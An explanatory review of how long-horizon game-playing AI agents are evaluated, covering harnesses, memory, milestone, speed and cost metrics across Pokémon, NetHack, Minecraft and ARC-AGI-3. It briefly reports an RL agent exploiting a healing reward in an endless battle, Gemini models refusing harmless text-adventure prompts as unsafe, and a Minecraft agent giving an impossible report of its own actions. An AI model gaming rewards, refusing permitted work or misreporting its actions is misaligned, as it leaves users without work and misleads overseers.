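# Evaluating long-horizon game-playing agents: progress measures, failure modes and transfer to other tasks

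## What a long-horizon game agent is and how a run works

A game-playing agent is a computer system that repeatedly observes the situation in a game, chooses an action and sees the result. Most recent agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, or on vision-language models, which also take images as input. They differ from chatbots mainly in that they work inside an environment that their actions change and that supplies feedback automatically, rather than answering a person and waiting for the next message. *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) counts games as one such environment, along with websites, operating systems and code.

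A task is long-horizon when it takes hundreds to many thousands of decisions that depend on one another. Finishing Pokémon Red, a 1996 role-playing game for Nintendo's Game Boy, is an example. The player crosses a whole region catching and training creatures, and getting past late obstacles often requires something from much earlier in the game. Even an opening stretch is long for an agent. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that ended at the first gym leader of Pokémon Emerald, a later game in the series. Average human players get there in an hour and 22 minutes, while agents needed thousands of steps and millions of tokens (word fragments) of reasoning.

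### One decision, from screen to button

Partway through Pokémon Red and Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the road. To get past, the player has to buy a drink from a vending machine and bring it back to the guard, which is a short detour for a person.

In the project Gemini Plays Pokémon, the independent developer Joel Zhang had Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro play Pokémon Blue on a live stream. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, describes the design. The model plays through a harness, the software that supplies its observations, tools, memory and prompts and carries out its actions. Suppose the character is standing near a vending machine. The harness reads facts from the game's working memory and lays some of them over a screenshot. It adds the current goals, a record of recent play and a text map of the places the character has already seen, then sends everything to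 the model as one input. The model reasons and replies with an action, such as moving four tiles up and then pressing the A button. The harness turns the reply into button presses, the character walks, and a menu opens. The harness then logs what happened and sends the next input.

That is one step. Zhang's project counts each batch of button presses as a single action, but other projects count differently, so a step count means little unless the project defines a step.

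Harnesses also differ in the information and actions they give the model. *Orak* (2025), a benchmark covering several video games, reads the Game Boy's memory and gives the model its coordinates, team and inventory as text. The model can use the eight Game Boy buttons or ready-made actions such as fleeing a battle. Karten and colleagues supply the picture along with the team's species, levels and health, but not items, moves or the state of puzzles. On an errand like the guard's, the first agent can find the drink in its text inventory, while the second has to open the bag and read the screen. In a more extreme case, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, played the online game World of Warcraft from the server's network packets, with no picture, as Downing reported in *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'* (2026).

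The agent gets so much of its input as text because Gemini 2.5 Pro had trouble reading the raw Game Boy screen. When Zhang removed the images for one portion of the game, the model played about as well. Reading game images was still a weak point for models in 2026. *AgentVQA* (2026) tested 22 models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about games, robots, websites and similar scenes. The best model got 58.5% right, and on the game questions, models mostly had trouble understanding the state shown in the picture.

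The harness can create obstacles that the game does not contain. Zhang's harness spaced out the button presses, which left the character unable to walk off two tiles on a downhill road because doing so required faster pressing. Gemini spent four hours trying to get out before it used a move that flies the character to another town.

### Hidden state, limited context and notes

The Game Boy screen shows only a small patch of the world around the character. The game is therefore partially observable, which means the agent sees only part of the game's state and has to infer or remember the rest.

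Karten and colleagues write the game as a Markov decision process with a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A* (the button inputs), a rule *T* that gives the chance of each next state, and a reward *R* of one point per milestone (a predefined event that counts as progress). A discount factor *γ* of 1 makes a late milestone worth as much as an early one. In such a process the next state depends only on the present state and the action, so an agent that could read the full state would need no memory. But the agent gets only an observation, and different states can produce the same observation. For example, the guard's gatehouse looks identical whether or not there is lemonade in the bag, so the agent needs its history to tell the two states apart.

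The model's weights do not change as it plays, so each input must include whatever part of that history the model needs. The context window limits how much text and how many images the model can take in at one time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's context window holds over a million tokens, but as the history grew well past 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans. Google calls this observation anecdotal.

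Harnesses therefore deliberately discard history. In Gemini Plays Pokémon, a summary replaces the record of actions every 100 turns, and the agent compresses the summaries again every 1,000 turns. Karten and colleagues mention a run in which Anthropic's Claude took 35,000 actions to complete a small section of the game. On the Gemini Plays Pokémon schedule, a run of that length would go through 350 summaries and 35 rounds of recompression, any of which can drop an important detail.

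The usual remedy is external memory, meaning notes, maps or files kept outside the running conversation that the harness or the model can retrieve later. Zhang's harness automatically stores each explored tile and the number of visits to it. Other set-ups let the model decide what to store. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows GPT-6 Astra doing this on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. The model wrote itself short notes recording the turn, its coordinates, whether it was carrying anything and which way it faced.

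An agent's notes can preserve mistakes as well as facts. The standard example involves a thirsty guard in Pokémon Blue. In later remakes of the game, the guard wants an item called TEA, which does not exist in Pokémon Blue. Gemini 2.5 Pro mixed up the versions and spent many hours looking for TEA or trying to give it to the guard. Google calls severe cases of this "context poisoning", in which the false belief gets into the goals and summaries, and from there into every later input.

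Such an error lasts because no event in the game contradicts it and each new summary draws on text that already contains it. The guard keeps blocking the road, as an agent that hasn't found the TEA would expect, and the agent can take an empty room to mean that the TEA is in another one. Zhang's harness used a second instance of Gemini to review play every 25 turns and look for hallucinations. But the reviewer read the same context as the player, and Google lists it among the sources of these fixations. Separate contexts may help. In a Minecraft run by a team of four agents, one agent reported coming back with twelve blaze powder, a needed ingredient, one second after burning to death. A teammate flagged the contradiction within three minutes.

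### In what sense the character has a body

An embodied agent acts from a position inside a physical or simulated space and sees only part of it. The Pokémon character fits this definition because it has a location, walls block it, and it has to walk to a place to find out what is there. It resembles a robot in these ways but in few others.

In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four copies of Google's Gemini 4 Argon one goal, to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. The agents wrote short programs, such as one that walks to given coordinates and mines the iron nearby, instead of pressing keys. They read their exact position and health as text instead of seeing pixels, and an open-source library handled the walking. This setup leaves out much of what a robot has to do, such as estimating its position from noisy sensors and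 controlling its motors continuously while wheels slip and objects shift.

Game agents can also recover from damage in ways that a robot can't. The four players died 605 times during the run. At one point all four deliberately jumped into the void to get home quickly, because a player who dies wakes up in bed. The game server failed or restarted six times and came back from a recent save.

Experimenters can also pause a game while the agent thinks, which they can't do with a falling robot. In a run through the puzzle game Portal that Notebookcheck covered, the game froze whenever GPT-6 Astra needed to think. *What Makes a Good Move?* (2026) describes VideoGameBench as having both real-time and paused play, which separates poor decisions from slow ones. Pausing is optional, and the Minecraft world kept running while the agents thought.

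### Why researchers use games, and which ones

Games are also convenient for experiments because they aren't real. An experimenter can start every model from the same saved position and let it fail any number of times. The dragon run covered a day of activity and included 605 deaths, but cost only about $520 at introductory list prices. Human baselines are easy to get because people already play games. Karten and colleagues report that a top speedrunner reached the first gym in 18 minutes, and ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public on its puzzles. The outcome is usually indisputable too. The server log records the dragon's death, so nobody has to judge the quality of the result as they would with an essay.

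Another, less practical reason is that language models have read a great deal about famous games, and playing them shows whether the models can use what they have read. Kenny (2026) notes in *An LLM Beat NetHack* that a model can explain a monster or an item well and then fail to apply that knowledge during play.

Different games stress different things:

- Atari games are short arcade titles with a running score, and a standard collection of them, the Arcade Learning Environment, drove a decade of work on learning by trial and error.
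- NetHack is a dungeon game drawn in text characters, with a new dungeon each time and permanent death.
- Minecraft is an open world of blocks where the player gathers materials and builds, in no prescribed order, though reaching the dragon takes a long chain of preparations.
- Text adventures describe each place in prose and accept typed commands, so they test exploration and inference without any vision.
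- Pokémon games combine a fixed map and story with puzzles and turn-based battles.
- Novel puzzle games such as ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, and the player has to work out both the rules and the goal.

### From specialists to general models

Until recently, strong game-playing agents were specialists, usually trained on one game at a time. They learned by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and shifts towards those that earn reward. These agents became superhuman at board games where both sides see everything, but their lead over humans was smaller in games with chance and hidden information. Long games with sparse rewards were harder. *PokeRL* (2026) trained agents to leave the house in Pokémon Red, explore the first town and win the first battle, and even that required purpose-built rewards, a record of visited tiles and modules to break up endless loops. Other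 reinforcement-learning projects got much further. Puffer completed Pokémon Red, and DreamerV3 learned from scratch to collect diamonds in Minecraft.

General models start with language, some knowledge of the game and the ability to write code, and they don't need training on playing that particular game. Voyager, an early Minecraft system, had a language model write programs and save the useful ones in a library. In 2025, models from Google and OpenAI finished Pokémon games using very different harnesses.

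Specialist agents still beat language models at competitive Pokémon battles in the PokeAgent competition, whose results Karten and colleagues published in March 2026. In the speedrun to the first gym, no frontier model made much progress without an elaborate harness, and the organisers' best baseline took about 1.8 times as long as an average person.

That picture was soon out of date. In January 2026 Kenny, a blogger, was building a NetHack harness by hand and watching models struggle with it. On September 21 GPT-6 Astra won the game on its third attempt, after 37,140 game turns, using a harness it had written itself. The same model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 when its harness preserved its reasoning between requests, and 62.7% when it had only its own notes. In October an agent beat Minecraft's Ender Dragon, which a 2022 benchmark had listed as a moonshot. Play could still be very uneven.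 In another Minecraft run, which lasted 141 hours, GPT-6 Astra got further than any other AI system but spent several hours just farming potatoes after an encounter with an exploding monster (Tom's Hardware, *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*). The line between specialist and generalist has also blurred. Downing's *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (2026) reports that Jev, a decision model that is not a language model, finished the game by picking from lists of options, with Claude Opus 5 coaching it when it got stuck.

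### What a score has to answer

The dragon run is about as clear a success as the field has. The agents reached the goal, in 27 hours and 14 minutes, so their progress is easy to score. Most runs stop somewhere in the middle, and evaluators have to decide how much credit to give for partial progress. The winning run used Gemini 4 Argon, a pathfinding library, a shared memory, four players instead of one and the Easy setting, and a single run cannot show how much each contributed. Faldor and colleagues write that complex software engineering demands the same long-horizon coding and coordination. That may well be right, but evidence that success in the game predicts success on other tasks has to come from measuring the same agents on those tasks.

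## Measuring how far an agent got

Evaluators can score an unfinished run in several ways. These methods often give different gaps between the same two agents, and sometimes put a different agent ahead.

### Finishing the game

The simplest measure is the completion rate, the share of runs that finish the game or the tested segment. It is hard to dispute, but it gives no credit for getting close. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) uses it for three of its six game environments, where every attempt scores either 0 or 100. One of the three is MiniHack, a set of short tasks built from NetHack. In its Quest task, the agent has to find an object that will get it across a river of lava, survive some monsters and kill the last one with a wand. None of the models tested in 2024 completed it. An agent that died in front of the last monster would have scored 0, the same as one that walked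 into the lava.

Better agents can achieve a success rate above zero. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on a harder Quest that begins with a maze. GPT-5 never succeeded when it had to choose individual game commands, but it succeeded in 25% of attempts when it could call ready-made skills, which are small programs for things like exploring a level or fighting the nearest monster. Two agents that always win are tied, so an evaluator who wants to separate them has to measure something else, such as speed, as the benchmark SpeedrunBench does.

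An evaluation needs to define what counts as finishing a game. Pokémon Red has two goals, beating the Champion and catching all 151 species, and most people stop after the Champion. *The Witness*, a detective story from the 1980s, has as many as 30 endings.

### The game's own points

Many games already keep score, which saves the evaluator some work, but a score can rise without the agent getting closer to winning. NetHack gives points for killing monsters, identifying objects, eating, collecting gold and going deeper into the dungeon. Winning means fetching the Amulet of Yendor from a dungeon of more than 50 levels and carrying it back to the surface. An agent that stays near the top can keep raising its score by killing monsters and collecting gold. The fighting may make its character stronger, but the agent gets no closer to the Amulet.

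Scores in human games of NetHack are only loosely related to winning. People win with anything from a few hundred thousand points to several million (Paglieri et al.), and expert players can win while deliberately keeping their score low (Cupiał et al.).

In-game points are still somewhat informative, since depth feeds into them and a hopeless agent will do badly on any measure. But they can change the size of a result. In the same games, Cupiał and colleagues found that giving GPT-5 skills instead of individual commands raised its in-game score 5.5 times, the depth it reached 3.8 times, and its progress on the BALROG measure 2.6 times. The skills helped on all three measures, but someone who wanted an impressive headline could report only the in-game score.

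Text adventures have the same problem. Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built the *TextQuests* benchmark from 25 Infocom games. They chose not to measure progress by the games' built-in points because the designers often meant those points to encourage exploring or replaying rather than to track the main story.

Points become a less reliable measure of progress when an agent is trained to earn them. *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent rewarded partly for restoring its Pokémon's health, since a player who heals tends to get further. Agents that started with the Pokémon called Bulbasaur discovered a nearly endless battle in which Bulbasaur and a wild Zubat drain health from each other, and every recovery earns reward. These agents healed about 399 times per run, compared with 23 for skilled human players. About 94% of them reached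 the cave where Zubats live, but none reached the city on the other side. The researchers designed this reward themselves, but an agent can exploit a game's built-in score in the same way.

### Counting milestones

Most evaluations of long games now count milestones. The evaluator lists *M* events that a player passes on the way through, and sets *m*ᵢ to 1 if the agent reached event *i* and to 0 if it didn't. Then

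progress = (*m*₁ + *m*₂ + … + *m*_M) / *M*

This is the total, undiscounted reward in Karten and colleagues' decision process, divided by the largest total possible.

The missing discount matters because a discounted progress measure would mostly reflect the opening minutes of play, though discounting may be a reasonable compromise in training. Reinforcement-learning agents usually train with a discount factor slightly below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. Pleines and colleagues used 0.997, so a point earned 3,000 steps from now is worth 0.997³⁰⁰⁰, or about a hundredth of a percent, of a point earned immediately. When they let the agent choose its first Pokémon, it consistently took Charmander, a poor choice against the first gym leader. Picking any of the three brought an immediate reward, and the other two were one and two steps further away. The gym fight was over 3,000 steps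 away.

A milestone percentage also depends on which events are counted and how large they are. The seven milestones that Pleines and colleagues track end at Cerulean City, about a fifth of the way through Pokémon Red, so an agent could score 100% with most of the game left to play. The researchers also counted smaller events, such as battles with other trainers and conversations that advance a quest. Their standard agent completed about 52 of these per run, slightly more than the human players did, but it reached only 4.2 of the seven milestones, while the humans reached all seven.

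The average number of milestones reached and the completion rate can rank the same two agents in opposite orders. One version of the agent had a memory that carried information from each step to the next. It averaged fewer than four milestones, which was below the standard agent's average, but it completed the whole segment in 21% of its runs, while the standard agent never did. The results varied a lot between training runs, so this is weak evidence that memory helps.

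### How the evaluator knows

Evaluations of Pokémon agents usually detect milestones by reading the game's memory. The game stores a marker when the player beats a gym leader or finishes a quest step, and the evaluation software checks for it. These checks are exact and take almost no computation, but they require preparation. Pokémon Red's source code is closed, so someone has to work out where in memory each fact is stored, then repeat the work for the next game. The software can read the memory for scoring while the agent sees only the screen.

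For text adventures, Phan and colleagues labelled the puzzles and events a player must get through to finish each game. An agent's progress is the highest percentage of those checkpoints it completed during the run, and the benchmark score is the average over all 25 games. In July 2025 the best model, xAI's Grok 4, scored 31.2% within a limit of 500 commands per game, and about twice that with the official hint booklets.

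Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues (2025), in *VideoGameBench*, wanted a method that would carry over easily to new games, and their answer was to use other people's videos. It works like this:

1. Find a YouTube walkthrough whose description gives the time at which each level or stage begins.
2. Save the picture on screen at each of those checkpoints.
3. Reduce each picture to a perceptual hash, a short string of bits that stays nearly the same when the picture changes only slightly.
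4. Compute the same kind of hash for every frame of the agent's game, and count the bits that differ from each checkpoint's hash. This count is called the Hamming distance.
5. If the distance falls below a threshold, credit the agent with that checkpoint.

The score then comes from the furthest checkpoint reached, but Zhang and colleagues describe two ways to calculate it. Their account of the detection method uses the checkpoint's time in a walkthrough, so an agent that reaches a checkpoint 30 minutes into a five-hour walkthrough has completed 10% of the game. Their description of the task instead divides each game evenly between its checkpoints, which is plain milestone counting and can give quite a different percentage.

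Matching pictures is reliable only if the checkpoint looks the same for every player and appears nowhere else in the game. An end-of-level screen usually qualifies, but a map that each player fills in differently does not. *ASH* (Schneider, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in searching for walkthrough videos that resembled its agent's situation. When the search compared videos by their single best-matching frame, it sometimes paired two clips because both contained a black screen.

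In VideoGameBench's first results, from May 2025, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored an average of 0.48% across ten games. The whole score came from one game, in which it reached the first checkpoint, about 4.8% of the way through. It reached no checkpoint in the other nine, so the benchmark recorded no progress in them. Each model had only one run per game.

### Milestones are unevenly spaced

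The milestone formula treats every gap between milestones as equal. Suppose a game has four milestones, and a person needs 2 minutes to reach the first, 3 more for the second, 5 for the third and 30 for the fourth. An agent that reaches the first three scores 75% by count but 25% by human time, because those three take a person 10 of the 40 minutes.

Real milestone lists look a lot like this. Schneider and colleagues timed twelve milestones in five human walkthroughs of Pokémon Emerald; the last milestone was defeating the first gym leader. The last two columns below compare the scores an agent would get by milestone count and by human time.

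| Milestone | Minutes from start (human average) | Score by count | Score by human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Set the clock at home | 7.9 | 8% | 5% |
| 2. Save the professor | 15.3 | 17% | 10% |
| 3. Oldale Town | 22.3 | 25% | 15% |
| 4. Route 103 | 24.1 | 33% | 16% |
| 5. Beat the rival | 26.4 | 42% | 18% |
| 6. Obtain the Pokédex | 28.7 | 50% | 19% |
| 7. Route 102 | 36.7 | 58% | 25% |
| 8. Petalburg City | 49.4 | 67% | 33% |
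| 9. Beat Team Aqua in the woods | 85.5 | 75% | 57% |
| 10. Route 104 | 89.7 | 83% | 60% |
| 11. Rustboro City | 101.0 | 92% | 68% |
| 12. Beat the gym leader | 149.5 | 100% | 100% |

The points do not represent equal amounts of playing time. An agent gets half of them for the first 29 minutes of play. A person needs less than two minutes to earn the fourth point and 48 minutes to earn the last.

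Schneider and colleagues timed the walkthroughs because they worried that a cluster of milestones between two agents' results would make a small lead look large. Their agent, ASH, learns from internet videos of the game whenever it gets stuck, and after eight hours of play it averaged 11.2 of the twelve milestones. The strongest alternative, Claude Opus 5 with a library of skills it could edit, averaged 9.25. Rounding the weaker result to 9, they put the difference at about 15 minutes of human play.

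Fifteen minutes is the time between milestones 9 and 11. It leaves out the extra 0.2, which falls in the long stretch before the gym leader and would add almost ten minutes if counted proportionally. But converting an average to minutes is doubtful anyway. Two runs that stop at milestones 9 and 12 average 10.5, as do two that stop at 10 and 11, but in human time the first pair averages 117 minutes and the second 95. It is safer to convert each run to minutes first and then average. Schneider and colleagues also write elsewhere that no alternative got past milestone 8 in Pokémon, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 9.25.

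An agent's progress can be scored by weighting each milestone by human time. Milestone *i* has a weight *w*ᵢ equal to the minutes a person needs for it, and the score is the sum of the weights of the milestones reached, divided by the total weight of all milestones.

Deciding which people to time is one difficulty. The walkthrough players needed 101 minutes just to reach the gym's city, while Karten and colleagues' average players reached the gym itself in 82 minutes. People who record walkthroughs may stop to explain things or look around, yet everyone else is measured against their times.

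A deeper problem is that human time reflects what is slow for humans, which may differ from what is slow for an agent. ASH initially got stuck at the second milestone, which takes a person seven minutes, because it couldn't yet use the battle menu. Gemini's long search for TEA is a similar case. Human minutes are still a better guide than a count of milestones to how much of the game an agent has completed, but they don't measure how hard the agent found it. A results table that names the milestones and gives the share of runs that reached each one lets readers apply their own weights.

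### Crafter and the value of rare achievements

Crafter, a small Minecraft-like survival game that Danijar Hafner released in 2021, takes a different approach. It has 22 achievements, from collecting wood to mining a diamond, and its score depends on how reliably an agent unlocks each one. Let *s*ᵢ be the percentage of runs in which the agent unlocks achievement *i*, and let *N* be the number of achievements. The score is

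*S* = exp( (1/*N*) Σ ln(1 + *s*ᵢ) ) − 1

The score is a geometric mean of the achievements' success percentages, computed by adding 1 to each percentage, averaging the logarithms, exponentiating the average and subtracting 1. Without the added 1, a single achievement at 0% would make the whole score zero. For the same average number of achievements per run, an agent scores lower if its success rates are uneven. An agent that unlocks each of the 22 achievements in half its runs scores 50, while one that always unlocks the same eleven and never the others scores √101 − 1, or about 9, although both average eleven achievements per run.

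This is because the logarithm rises steeply near zero. Raising one achievement from 0% to 1% of runs adds slightly more to the score than raising another from 50% to 100%. Many agents can collect wood repeatedly, so this weighting is useful to a researcher who wants to know whether an agent can ever discover the hard things, but much less useful to a user who wants dependable behaviour.

The steepness also makes the score sensitive to luck when there are few runs. With ten runs, collecting a diamond once by luck raises that achievement's success rate from 0% to 10%. For the uneven agent above, this would raise the score from about 9.0 to 10.2, an increase of more than a tenth, while the plain average would rise from 50% to 50.5%.

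Paglieri and colleagues include Crafter in BALROG but score it by the plain average share of its 22 achievements that an agent unlocks. By that measure, GPT-4o got 33.1% in 2024, or about seven achievements per run. This number is not comparable to Crafter scores from the reinforcement-learning literature, although both run from 0 to 100 and come from the same game.

### The chance of winning from here

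A good list of milestones is harder to write for NetHack because the game has few compulsory stops. Paglieri and colleagues instead built their measure from records of human games. For each game, they recorded the dungeon levels and experience levels reached (characters gain experience levels mostly by fighting) and whether the player won. From this they estimated how often players who reach a given dungeon or experience level go on to win. In a hypothetical example, if 1,000 players reached a dungeon level and 50 of them won, reaching that level would score 5%.

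This gives two curves, one for dungeon level and one for experience level. The researchers set the starting level on each to 0% and winning the game to 100%. An agent's score is whichever curve gives the higher value, which Cupiał and colleagues write as

progress = max( *p*_DLvl(*d*\*), *p*_xlvl(*x*\*) )

where *d*\* is the highest dungeon level the agent reached and *x*\* is its highest experience level.

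This measure is tied much more closely to winning than NetHack's points are, and collecting gold on the first floor doesn't raise it. Its low percentages are easy to misread, though. With skills, GPT-5 reached between the fifth and sixth dungeon level on average, more than a tenth of the way down, but scored 4.64% because most people who get that far still lose.

The measure also takes its probabilities from human players, who have usually collected decent armour and learned when to run away by the time they reach level 10. An agent that takes every staircase it finds may arrive with a weak character and only a few turns to live, yet it gets the same credit. Taking the higher of the two curves makes this worse, because an agent that gets deep into the dungeon loses no credit for a low experience level. The 4.64% therefore places GPT-5 on a scale defined by human players, rather than predicting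 that it would win about one game in twenty.

Scores on this scale have quickly become outdated. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview had the best average, 1.57%, and the best single run by any model reached only the third dungeon level. In September 2026, Cupiał and colleagues published results for GPT-5, which scored 1.78% with individual commands and 4.64% with skills. GPT-6 Astra won the game that same month, which counts as 100%, so 4.64% is not the state of the art. The win shows little about how large the improvement is, because it was a single game with a different harness, while the 4.64% is an average of 32 games.

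BALROG's headline number averages very different kinds of percentage across six environments: completion rates for three, shares of achievements or subtasks for two, and odds based on human play for NetHack. A five-point gain could mean slightly more reliable success at simple tasks or a large improvement in NetHack. The average can also reflect factors unrelated to play. In 2024, Google's interface flagged the harmless prompts in BALROG's text adventures as unsafe and often refused to answer, so the Gemini models scored 0% there, and that score was included in their averages.

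### Side trips, skipped steps and lost ground

All of these measures work best when a game has to be played in a fixed order. In Pokémon Red, the player can leave Cerulean City for Vermilion City without beating Misty, Cerulean's gym leader, and the agents that Pleines and colleagues trained often did. A milestone count takes off a point for the missing badge, while VideoGameBench's rule, which counts only the furthest checkpoint, would take off nothing. Neither is obviously right, because going on to Vermilion City is real progress but the player will eventually have to come back for the badge.

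Distance from the starting point is a misleading measure of progress when a game requires the player to backtrack. The sixth milestone in Pokémon Emerald requires the player to return to the starting town and collect the Pokédex, so by this measure a successful agent would appear to go backwards. Milestones avoid this problem by counting events and ignoring position. Pleines and colleagues avoided it more simply, by starting their agent after an early errand that sends the player to one town and back. This made training easier, but we can learn little from their results about whether the agent can retrace its steps when a task requires it.

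BALROG's NetHack measure can also misjudge progress because it uses the deepest dungeon level an agent reaches. Descending a side branch called the Gnomish Mines increases this level without leading to the Amulet, and GPT-5 with skills went into it in 47% of its games. A player who has the Amulet must also climb all the way back up, and an agent halfway through that climb gets no more credit for depth than one that has just started it.

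Dungeon level, furthest checkpoint and the TextQuests percentage all record the best point so far, so they never fall when the agent loses progress. Sometimes this is fair. TextQuests saves the game after every command and lets the agent go back to any earlier point, so an agent that reaches 40% and then returns to 20% can still restore the 40% save. Similarly, a player keeps a gym badge whatever happens next.

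A flat line on a best-so-far curve can mean that the agent is training its team for a hard fight, walking in circles, or making its way back after a defeat. When all of a player's Pokémon faint, the game sends the player back to the last place they healed, or home if they have never healed. This happened to Pleines and colleagues' standard agent about nine times per run, and to the human players about twice. These setbacks don't lower the curve, so to see them an evaluator also has to plot the agent's current position, or measure its movement directly, as the Pokémon benchmark PokeGym does.

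Choosing the best of several attempts raises a score in a similar way. The research group Epoch AI tests models on the card game Earthborne Rangers by letting each one play ten times and reporting the better of the last two playthroughs. The models know this in advance and can use the first eight to experiment and take notes, so the design rewards learning, but it also raises the reported score. If a model is equally likely to score 40 or 60 on each playthrough, its average is 50, but the better of two playthroughs averages 55, because the result is 40 only when both score 40.

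## Measuring speed, cost and variation between runs

Speed can separate agents that all complete the same task. *SPEEDRUNBENCH* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) had language models play Pokémon Blue up to the first gym badge. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 all earned the badge, but Opus 5 took 160,021 game frames, GPT-5.6 Sol took 283,474 and Grok 4.6 took 477,140. The human record is about 40,435 frames.

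A Game Boy draws about 60 frames, or screen refreshes, a second, so the record comes to a little over 11 minutes of play and the models' runs to about 45, 79 and 133 minutes. All three models used the same harness at their highest reasoning setting, so the surrounding software can't explain the gaps between them.

Speed is also a useful measure because agents are unlikely to reach the limit of how fast a game can be finished. A run can nearly always be faster, and proving that it can't would mean ruling out every other route through the game. But the human record is a demanding comparison, because it is the best of many attempts by people who specialise in the game, while each model has only a single time.

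### Steps, button presses and frames

Many projects report steps instead of frames, but steps are harder to compare. In the speedrun track of the PokéAgent competition, each time the agent sends button presses to the game counts as one step, however many presses it sends, so ten moves sent together take one step instead of ten. The organisers' own agent also has a pathfinding tool that can reduce a walk across town to one decision.

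Karten and colleagues mention that GPT-5 finished a whole Pokémon game in 6,470 steps, less than a fifth of the 35,000 that Claude used on one small section. GPT-5 surely did better, but the ratio is a poor measure of how much better, because the two projects used different harnesses and may have counted steps differently.

Counting individual button presses removes the advantage of sending them in large batches, but it leaves out time the character spends waiting. Counting frames includes that time, along with every walking animation and line of dialogue, so an agent that never finds the option for faster text will use more frames throughout the game. That penalty is reasonable in a speedrun, but someone interested in route planning may prefer to count presses.

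### Whether the game waits

The PokéAgent speedrun to Pokémon Emerald's first gym leader has 15 milestones. The organisers rank agents by the share of milestones reached, then rank those that reach all 15 by time, with the number of steps as a tie-breaker. The game runs in real time, so it continues while the agent chooses its next action.

Of 22 teams with valid entries, six finished. The winner, Heatz, took 40 minutes and 13 seconds and used 1,608 steps. The team Deepest used the fewest steps, 649, and came fifth. Heatz took about half as long as the average person (1:22:05) and more than twice as long as the top speedrunner (18 minutes).

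Heatz averaged one and a half seconds per step. Deepest finished behind the fastest agent that relied on a language model during play, which took 1:29:17, so it must have averaged more than eight seconds per step. Heatz also used a language model, but only before play, to split the route into subgoals and write a script for each one. The team then trained small neural networks to imitate the scripts and improved the networks by reinforcement learning. The networks play quickly because most of the reasoning was done before the timed run. Heatz's 40 minutes and 1,608 steps do not include that preparation.

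In GPT-6 Astra's Portal run of September 2026, by contrast, the game was paused while the model was thinking. Portal is a puzzle game in which the player links distant surfaces with portals. An enthusiast known as CozyBlaze set up the run. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*, the software unpaused the game only to carry out the model's inputs. The full recordings last about 24 hours, but a version with the pauses cut lasts about two.

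The game was paused for roughly eleven twelfths of the run. The model made 3,336 tool calls (requests to the software that controls the game), averaging about 26 seconds each, and the game ran for about two of those seconds. Some of Portal's rooms contain turrets that open fire when the player comes into view, so 24 seconds of thought in front of one would be fatal in real time. The run is good evidence that the model could work out the puzzles and carry out the solutions, but not that it could do so at the game's normal speed. Neither the total time nor the time in play is directly comparable with a person's time, because a person's two hours would include thinking.

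A time limit can change how an agent plays. In PokéAgent's separate competition for Pokémon battles, agents built on language models often switched to cruder methods when they ran short of time, or lost on time. The organisers have since added a leaderboard with a much longer timer to separate reasoning from speed.

SpeedrunBench is less clear about whether its frame counts include thinking time. Fujinuma and colleagues define a game as advancing by one frame with each input, which would exclude it. But they also describe their agents as choosing actions "while the game runs". If the game did keep running, some of Grok 4.6's 477,140 frames show a character standing still while the model generates its next input.

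### Tokens and money

The Portal run would have cost $571.18, or about 17 cents per tool call, at OpenAI's list price for pay-per-use API access. CozyBlaze paid through a $200 subscription instead. Only the list-price figure can be compared with other published runs, and it changes whenever a company revises its prices.

Tokens are a steadier measure of how much text a model handled, though companies split text into tokens differently and charge different prices for them. The PokéAgent organisers plot time, steps, tokens and cost at each milestone for five models in the same harness, and these measures rank the models differently. Gemini 3 Flash finished fastest, in about 2 hours 24 minutes on average, but took more steps than Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also finished, but cost three to four times as much as the Gemini models.

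The cost of one successful run can be much lower than the average cost of getting a success, because failed attempts also cost money. If each attempt costs $500 and one in five succeeds, a success costs $2,500 on average. CozyBlaze has only a single run, which gives no success rate for this calculation, and warns against treating that run as a benchmark.

### Scoring actions against a human baseline

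ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar puzzle games, combines completion and efficiency in one score. Each game consists of levels. An agent scores zero on a level it doesn't complete, and on a completed level it scores

*S* = min( 1.15, (*h* / *a*)² )

where *a* is the number of actions the agent took and *h* is the human baseline for that level. The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives the example of a level that takes a person 10 actions and an agent 100. The ratio is 0.1, and squaring it gives 0.01, or 1%. An agent that took 20 actions would score 25%. One that took only 5 would have a squared ratio of 4, which the cap reduces to 1.15, or 115%.

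The formula printed in the report applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a score of 132%, but the report's text gives the maximum as 115%. *VISTA* (2026), which tests another agent on these games, reports that the official scorer uses the version above.

ARC Prize squares the ratio because it considers half credit too generous for an agent that takes twice as many actions as a person. It also gives later levels more weight, since the first level is a tutorial that random play can sometimes solve. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. A second cap limits the game's score to the combined weight of the levels the agent completed, so very fast play on early levels can't make up for unsolved ones.

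An agent that fails to finish a game can score higher than one that finishes. An agent that solves the first three of five levels in as many actions as a person takes, then gets stuck, scores 6/15, or 40%. One that solves all five but takes twice as many actions as a person on each scores 25%. This scoring fits ARC Prize's aim of measuring how efficiently a system learns something new, but it also means that GPT-6 Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% under different harnesses are not the shares of puzzles it solved.

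Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so an agent can reason at length or simulate its next twenty moves in a program without lowering its score. ARC Prize's leaderboard plots score against the cost of each run, so readers can see whether a high score was expensive.

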